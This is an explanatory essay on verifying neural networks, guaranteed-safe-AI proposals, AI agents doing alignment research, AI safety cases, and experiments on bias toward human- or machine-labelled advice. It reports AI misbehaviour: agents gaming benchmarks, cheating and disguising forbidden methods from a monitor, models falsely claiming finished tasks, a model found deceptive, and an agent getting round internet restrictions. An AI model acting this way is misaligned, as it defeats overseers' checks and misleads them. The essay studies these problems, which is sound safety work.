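Many questions that took Reluplex hours now take the best verification tools minutes or less. Researchers have held an annual competition for these tools since 2020, and its test problems include the ACAS Xu networks. The tools can also handle much larger networks that recognise images, but there they usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture will not change the network's answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images.

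Aviation rules have moved more slowly, and regulators have mostly started with systems that stay fixed once in use. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes these from systems that keep learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened consultation on its first detailed proposals for machine learning in November 2025. Starting with fixed systems is sensible because a proof about a network no longer applies once its weights change.

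A faster tool that could handle billions of weights would still not be enough to verify a large language model, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. Katz and colleagues, by contrast, could write down what it means for another aircraft to be directly ahead and approaching.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to extend this approach to AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure and other systems that already have to meet strict standards. They think the developers of any system above some level of risk or capability should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, is a co-author.

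The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

The work on ACAS X had a world model (the equations for the aircraft's motion), a specification (no near collision) and a verifier (KeYmaera, together with the comparison with the table). An AI system could in principle design the safety measure, as a computer designed the table, without anyone having to trust the designer.

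Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the world model is the weak point. A proof applies to symbols and rules that people have fully specified, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules for the real world. Even if they did, he argues, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove anything strong.

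Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so he thinks a model that could prove a molecule harmless is far beyond what anyone can build. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not see this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Supporters reply that engineers have rarely used formal methods partly because proofs took so much work, and that AI systems can increasingly do this work. They also expect people to need stronger guarantees as AI makes attackers more capable. This reply answers the complaint about effort well, but not Dickson's objection, which would apply even if proofs took no effort.

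A world model can be useful without being exact. Jeannin and colleagues did not have to predict what a pilot would do during the delay, because their proof covered every acceleration up to a limit. Engineers could similarly prove, without modelling everything in the factory, that a robot arm will never exceed a certain speed. A device could also monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a simpler system if they do not.

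This reply works for systems with a limited job but is less convincing for a general-purpose AI, which could cause harm by giving advice, writing software or persuading someone to do something dangerous. A model of the world broad enough to include everything people might do in response would probably allow almost any outcome, so the verifier could not prove that the system was safe. Aircraft are also an unusually easy case because their motion is well understood and there is an agreed definition of a near collision. Even so, the first proofs had to assume that the other aircraft flew straight.

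Since 2024, researchers have made the most visible progress on the verifier. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many with Lean proofs that software can check. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes how engineers can rewrite part of a verified model and carry its proof over, using the ACAS X safe regions as an example. Keeping a proof up to date when a design changes would then take less work.

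ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a £59 million programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to develop tools for all three parts. Its planned applications are limited ones, such as managing electricity networks, where engineers already have good models and can say what counts as a failure. Nobody has yet produced a general-purpose AI system with the kind of guarantee the proposal describes.

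## Alignment research carried out by AI systems

Developers cannot yet prove a general-purpose AI system safe the way researchers proved the safe regions for ACAS X. Instead, they try to make the system pursue what its developers and users intend, which is called *alignment*, and run experiments to see how far they have succeeded. AI systems now carry out some of this research, so one machine designs a safety measure for another.

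### Why developers want AI systems to do this research

The main reason to have AI systems do alignment research is a shortage of human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Anthropic adds that safety research has to keep pace as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. A company can start a thousand copies of an AI agent much faster than it can hire a thousand specialists.

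*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also describes a longer-term plan. People first confirm that they can trust one AI agent, which then helps to align a slightly more capable successor, which helps to align the next, and so on. If each step is small, each agent should be able to do the research its step requires, even when that research is beyond people's abilities.

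An AI system doing alignment research may have the fault it is supposed to fix. A developer who asks an AI system how to make AI systems honest is relying on that system's honesty. A model that has learned to please its users may also write research that pleases its reviewers, whether or not the research is right. More of its wrong answers would then pass review, and in the earlier calculation this made even a solver with a good record less trustworthy.

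### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that resembles people's future position, in which they may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model acted as the teacher and labelled examples, often wrongly. A larger model had to learn from these labels and still do better than its teacher. The score was

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

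Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 70% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

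The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks. The researchers took two methods developed for judging which of two chat replies people would prefer and tried them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming. The researchers also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, and the model's score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

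The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a question was often the right one, so an agent could do well by ignoring the teacher. In the programming data, an agent worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which groups were more often correct. The researchers had tried hard to remove such patterns, and ended up using only the chat data for the search. They concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents cannot exploit.

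### Ten alignment failures

Two members of that team then took part in a broader experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents were given ten known faults to reduce in small language models.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth |
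| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or other data |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
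| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, after four other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours:

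1. It read the survey, searched the web and looked at what the other agents had tried.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a rationale afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and decided whether it followed the rules.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its scores for all five agents to see.

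The rules barred the agents from training the small model to imitate Claude or any other advanced model, using a larger model to produce training data, or using data from the tests. The agents therefore could not simply pass on their own good behaviour, and almost every method relied on the small model's own outputs and on labels that simple rules could assign.

The researchers measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. A method that raised the score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is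 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero.

A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score fell entirely below the original model's interval. This rule may miss small losses.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. To check whether the improvement was real, the researchers had kept back one benchmark for each failure that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a program that runs simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and the trained models did better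 than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

The Petri results are the most convincing because the researchers had not used Petri to choose any methods, whereas they had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further. They also found that when the agents worked against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Several different benchmarks evidently leave a smaller specification gap than one, although they may all miss the same problems.

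### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Every researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years, and had published a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

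The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents received a score after every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. The researchers who ran the study acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that specialists at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

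Anthropic's figures for deception show how much the choice of comparison matters. The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that one person's untested idea closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

The result is more informative about cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that train the small models, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. An employer might prefer about 150 methods that the agents had already tested to one person's idea, even if that idea were better.

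The researchers also gave some agents a human idea to start from. These agents did no better than those that chose their own direction, which suggests that current agents may not need such guidance on this kind of problem. Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different direction helped considerably, so whether guidance helps may depend on the problem.

### Aligning a more capable model

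In the main experiment, the agents trained small models far weaker than themselves. The long-term plan requires agents to align models stronger than themselves, so Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

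This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Sonnet 5 used its Petri scores to improve the training data, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic says the winning solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure, but that comparison is generous because the full procedure has to deal with much more than ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

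They also looked for cheating in the main experiment and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. But Claude Opus 4.8 both made the attempts and had the final say on whether suspicious ones were cheating, so it might have overlooked kinds of cheating that it did not recognise as wrong. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

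### How honest research can still mislead

Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine the rest of alignment research. They set aside the possibility that the agents are *scheming* (pursuing a hidden aim) and argue that the plan could fail even if every agent does its best.

Their argument starts from the purpose of the research, which is to help people decide whether to use each new agent in the chain. That decision depends on an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. A wrong assessment affects later agents too, because the agent it approves will help to assess its successor. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about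 60%.

Producing the assessment involves questions that are hard to check. Following Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear standard of success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much larger one.

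These tasks are hard to avoid because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. They cannot give an advanced AI system the opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much each one reveals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which training a model harder on a substitute measure improved its real performance at first, then made it worse.

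People make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI system's mistakes may be harder to find:

- Training rewards the system for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people miss.
- It may make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is taking a test.
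- It may rely on arguments or concepts that people cannot follow.
- It produces so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Even if every individual study is correct, combining them can lead to a very misleading conclusion. In an invented example, ten studies of a new model all come out in its favour. Each had a 90% chance of doing so if the model was safe and a 45% chance if it was scheming. Someone who began with even odds and treated the studies as independent would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and so would have come out favourably whatever the model was like, the chance of scheming is about 20%.

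Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same weights and training. The August experiment gives some sign of this: 98% of the agents' methods on sycophancy used the same published technique, and 95% of those on power seeking used the same general type of training. This similarity did no harm in the experiment, because the tests showed whether the methods worked, but it could do a good deal where agents also have to decide what the tests mean.

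The last step in Bowkis and colleagues' argument is that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because developers could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake in its assessment. Physicists did get that chance with the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. They widely believed in it in the nineteenth century, and later experiments and theory led them to give it up.

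The argument is strong on how evidence combines, but less convincing on whether machine errors are harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so the figures are evidence that the models are often unreliable, but not that their mistakes escape notice. Correction also still works to some extent. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. The argument is strongest for later systems whose faults tests like these do not detect.

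### Whether checking is easier than doing

This dispute rests on a more general one about whether people can judge alignment research that they could not have produced. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in his 2022 essay *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* that they can, because evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. People who could never build a smartphone can tell which of two is better, and reviewing a research paper takes much less work than writing one. If the same is true of alignment research, people can let AI systems produce it and reject whatever is bad. Leike also expected AI systems to help with the evaluation.

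John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the principle the same month in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General*. He thought people get the idea from problems such as factorising a number, which belong to a class that computer scientists define by how easy an answer is to check. For other problems, checking an answer is harder than producing one. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

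Großmann cites similar results about AI. Deciding whether one common type of neural network meets an alignment requirement for every possible input is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. For more powerful kinds of system, no general method of deciding this exists. He points out that these results describe the worst case and do not show that every system is hard to check. Wentworth's example has the same limitation. Someone who wants a program that stops can ask for a proof that it does, and reject any program without one. This would also work for alignment if people could say exactly what the proof had to establish, but for most of the important questions they cannot.

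Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more pessimistic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that no AI output would be both powerful enough to make the world safe and simple enough for people to check before they used it. In interviews the following year he said that if the checker has a flaw, a more capable system will be better at finding it. He also argued that experts had disagreed for years about which approaches to alignment could work, and that outsiders had no reliable way to tell who was right.

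The field's long disagreements are good evidence against a simple version of Leike's claim. They should have ended sooner if judging alignment ideas were as easy as comparing smartphones. But they mostly concern systems that did not yet exist, so nobody could settle them by experiment. Experiments can settle other questions, such as whether a training method makes a particular model less sycophantic.

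Joe Carlsmith took up this difference in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He separated research by how people evaluate it:

| Type of research | How people can check it |
|---|---|
| Improving a number, such as a benchmark score | Measure the number |
| Ordinary experimental science | Examine the methods, repeat the experiment and test the predictions |
| Conceptual research, such as whether a safety argument will hold for much more capable systems | Mostly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle it |

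Carlsmith thought conceptual research posed the greatest difficulty, and that people should automate experimental research first. The results could then help them judge how far to trust AI systems with conceptual questions, for instance by showing how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

This seems the most useful way to divide the question, and it explains why the August experiment and the argument by Bowkis and colleagues can both be right. The agents in the experiment improved benchmark scores. Whether those benchmarks capture deception is an experimental question, and whether a model that passes them will stay honest when it is more capable than its examiners is largely a conceptual one. Leike now treats fuzzy tasks as a separate problem.

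### Debate between models

One aid is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to search a long argument for them. The three researchers hope that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth.

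In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was just less capable.

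The second situation is closer to alignment research. A debater can settle a question about a story by quoting the right passage, but there may be no passage that settles what an experiment shows about a future AI system. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, similarly argue that breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones better, and that experts will still disagree on some of these. Existing forms of debate also assume that the smaller answers fit together like the steps of a deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption.

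Researchers could measure how serious these limits are without waiting for more advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer, letting them use debate as an aid, and measuring how often they reach the experts' conclusion. They also suggest using research problems that people solved too recently for the AI system to have learned the answers.

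### Independent replication

Replication is an older remedy, but alignment researchers seem to use it little. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone. He calculates that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result suggests that anyone comparing AI research with human research should not assume that human research is well checked.

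AI agents could make replication much cheaper, since they can rerun an experiment for a few dollars. They are less suited to judging whether the experiment was sound. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced *HackBench* in October to test whether research agents can find where a piece of work has exploited a shortcut, and current agents do not do this well enough. The same paper found that people remain pivotal to AI-assisted research, particularly in coming up with ideas. It studied the creation of benchmarks, the same work that Chen and colleagues left to people.

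Who does the replication also matters. If a second copy of Claude repeats the first copy's experiment and agrees with its interpretation, the agreement may come from their common training. A different company's model would be a better check, and a human team with different methods would be better still. The failed attempt to use one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 was an informative replication because the researchers changed the model, the data and the training system all at once.

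### Safety cases

Developers eventually have to combine this evidence and make a decision. Companies in aviation and nuclear power do this with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted for its early sketches, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Bowkis and colleagues worry that a case could be compelling without being valid.

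On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It had just paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describe the main proposals:

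- Developers write a safety case before a major training run, and several senior managers review it. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- AI agents and people check the training data, and the scoring penalises models that exploit flaws in their training environment.
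- Developers track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training cannot continue.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.
- Developers keep records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers can trace everything they used it for, such as producing training data or grading other models.

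The last of these is particularly relevant to automated research. If Claude Sonnet 5 turned out to have a hidden fault, Anthropic would need to know which later models were trained on data it produced.

The guidelines do not cover how a model is used after training. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi thought the plan would be a great advance if OpenAI carried it out in full, but was not sure it would be enough. One weakness is that the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. A veto also helps only if the reviewer can find the mistakes in the argument, and a safety case can run to hundreds of pages.

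OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, which gives someone outside management a role.

Twelve days later the company proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI systems can surpass human abilities until developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. This would help keep alignment research within what people can check. OpenAI suggests that companies compare their models partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts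 what comes next in a text. Perplexity may help show when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, but it cannot show whether those safeguards work.

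## Experiments in which the same answer is labelled human or machine

Someone reviewing a machine's work, such as a safety case that an AI system helped to write, may judge it differently because they know where it came from. Psychologists study this influence by showing the same answer to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that it came from a person and the other that it came from a machine, and comparing their reactions. Since only the label differs, any difference in reactions beyond chance must come from the label.

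Other experiments ask people to compare a real human answer with a real machine answer, with and without labels. If their preference changes when the researchers hide the labels, the labels caused the change. A preference for one answer isn't by itself proof of prejudice, since that answer may be better.

### People who saw an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known work in this field, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), reports five studies without labels, with 2,367 participants in total. In three, participants used application forms to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same information, and participants then chose whether its forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine a cash bonus.

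The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about the states. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though most of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In the four studies that tested the effect on confidence, watching the model reduced confidence in it by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations, estimated from the reported test results. Watching a person significantly reduced confidence in that person in only one.

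Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15, which was still much too high. They were wrong, however, to replace the model with a forecaster who would get only about two right.

Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. This can be a good reason to forgive a person's errors, but it did not apply here because nobody in the first student study received feedback during the forecasts that earned the bonus, and in the airline studies the bonus depended on a single forecast.

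### Identical advice with different labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did use labels, and found a preference for algorithms. Each participant made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as other people's view or as the output of an algorithm. They measured its influence as

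weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant estimates that a man in a photograph weighs 183 pounds, and the advice is 163. If the participant revises the estimate to 174, it has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 45%.

| Task | Participants | Average weight, "algorithm" label | Average weight, "people" label |
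|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

The differences in the first and third tasks were a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect. But when 119 specialist researchers predicted the result of the third experiment, on average they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

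Participants gave the advice too little weight under either label. Someone who hears one other person's estimate should usually move about halfway towards it, and further towards an average of many estimates. The "algorithm" label made people more accurate by moving them closer to the advice, but only because the advice was good. They knew nothing about the algorithm's record, so they might well have moved closer to a bad number too.

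### Advertisements and moral advice

These experiments used simple models that produced only a number. Later researchers studied language models, whose answers people can read and assess for themselves.

Zhang and Gosline (2023) asked ten professional writers and ChatGPT-4 to produce advertisements and campaign messages, either alone or with the other's draft to work from. They then had 1,203 people rate the results. People who knew that a professional alone had written a text were 0.09 points more satisfied with it, on a seven-point scale, than people who knew nothing about its origin. They were also willing to pay about 20% more for it. Knowing that AI had written or helped write a text made no significant difference.

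Zhang and Gosline describe this as favouritism towards people rather than aversion to AI. The distinction helps explain what people feel but matters less for the outcome, because when a client must choose between two advertisements, raising the rating of the human one has the same effect as lowering the rating of the other. In their study, the increase was too small to put the professionals ahead of ChatGPT-4.

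Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, turned to a subject on which many people think machines have no business giving advice. They took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them too. GPT-4 received one of Appiah's replies as a model, so that differences in style would matter less. The researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups:

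- People who saw only the dilemmas preferred to hear from an AI system rather than a human expert 27.4% of the time.
- People who read both answers, with the sources shown, found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time.
- People who read both answers without the sources found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that reading the advice made people more willing to accept it. But the question also changed, from whose advice people would prefer to receive to which advice was more useful, and this may account for some of the rise. The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the difference of about seven percentage points measures the effect of the label alone. The effect was small, but it changed which adviser most choices favoured.

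Meincke and colleagues also cite earlier research by Dillion and colleagues (2025), in which people who did not know the source rated GPT-4o's moral advice above Appiah's. The newer experiment improves on it by using only columns published after GPT-4's release, which the model was less likely to have seen in training.

The participants judged how useful the advice seemed, and there was no agreed answer to compare it with, so neither result shows that the advice was morally right. In a smaller pilot study, 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics also judged the advice without knowing its source. Those who compared the two answers chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

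### Why the results differ

The findings on aversion and appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the person. Participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms on numerical tasks and lose confidence when they see them make mistakes.

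People's preferences also depend on what the machine is compared with. The 2019 experiments compared an algorithm with ordinary people's estimates, whereas GPT-4 was compared with a human expert. A person can consistently prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess and a philosopher to an algorithm. People are also attached to their own judgement, and the preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

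The type of task also has some effect. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, while consumers are reluctant to let algorithms make medical decisions or perform tasks that seem subjective. But subjectivity cannot be the whole explanation, since people gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction.

Finally, the effect of a label depends on what else people can see. People who see only the label must rely on their general beliefs about machines, which are a worse guide to the quality of the advice than reading it.

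### When a discount for machine origin is prejudice

As the earlier calculation showed, it is reasonable to trust a machine's answers less if it has a poor record. This lower trust becomes prejudice if the judge would not apply it to a person with the same record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments from which other researchers had concluded that patients always prefer human medical care. They found that patients preferred the human when the two providers had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when its record was better.

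These patients were evidently not hostile to machines as such, but accuracy cannot explain why they preferred a doctor when the records were equal. Some may have wanted a doctor who could answer questions or take responsibility for a mistake, which is reasonable in medical care. Their preference would be prejudice only if they thought the machine's diagnosis was less likely to be correct despite the equal records.

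The choices of participants in the airline studies are harder to defend, because watching the model made them less likely to choose it even though they could see that its errors were about half the size of their own. In the moral advice experiment, readers had the full argument in front of them, so knowing its source could help them little in judging whether it was good. Some may have believed that advice on grief or infidelity is better from someone who has experienced them. That would be a reason to give a person's unexplained advice more weight, but a weak reason to mark down an argument they could assess themselves.

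Prejudice can also favour the machine, as when a traveller trusts a route just because a computer calculated it. Even distrust based on a real record can become unfair if the record is out of date. For example, GPT-4's mistakes in 2023 are poor evidence about a model released in 2026.

### Language models as judges

AI systems now do some of the checking. In the August 2026 experiment on alignment failures, for example, the agents and the monitor that reviewed their code ran on the same Claude model. If models favour machine-written work, a model that reviews it may approve too much of it.

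In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from research on employment discrimination to test whether language models favour machine-written text. They asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two options, one described by a person and the other by a language model. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, the models tended to favour the machine-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films.

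This might only mean that the machine-written product descriptions were better, so the researchers also asked people to choose. The models preferred the machine-written ones more strongly than people did. People's taste is a good standard for product descriptions, which are meant to persuade people, though it is not a perfect measure of quality.

A study of hiring found a similar bias. According to its summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or by other models, even when the content was equally good. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés.

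Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers can test a judge model by giving it wrong answers from people and from several models, then comparing how often it accepts each kind. If it accepts wrong answers from its own model family more often than others, they need a different judge.

### Blind review and what it hides

An obvious remedy is blind review, in which the judge does not know who or what produced an answer. It works well against the effect of a label, as the experiment with *The Ethicist* showed. It is less effective against a model's preference for its own writing, which does not depend on a label. The résumé study links this preference to models' ability to recognise their own text, and two methods aimed at that ability substantially reduced the preference.

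People can sometimes recognise a machine's writing too, so removing the label does not guarantee that a review is blind. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral judgements by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. When then asked to identify the source of each judgement, they did significantly better than chance.

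Blind judges may also reward good writing instead of good reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that GPT-4's high ratings came from its style, and notes that undergraduates wrote the human answers. This is a serious problem for blind review of language models, which can write fluently even when they are wrong.

Hiding the source also hides information that a judge may need. A judge doesn't need to know the source of a pair of factors, because anyone can check them by multiplying. But a judge who sees only a recommended drug dose cannot consider the adviser's record or find out who is responsible for mistakes. If five anonymous reports recommend the same dose, the judge also cannot tell whether they came from five independent experts or five copies of one model.

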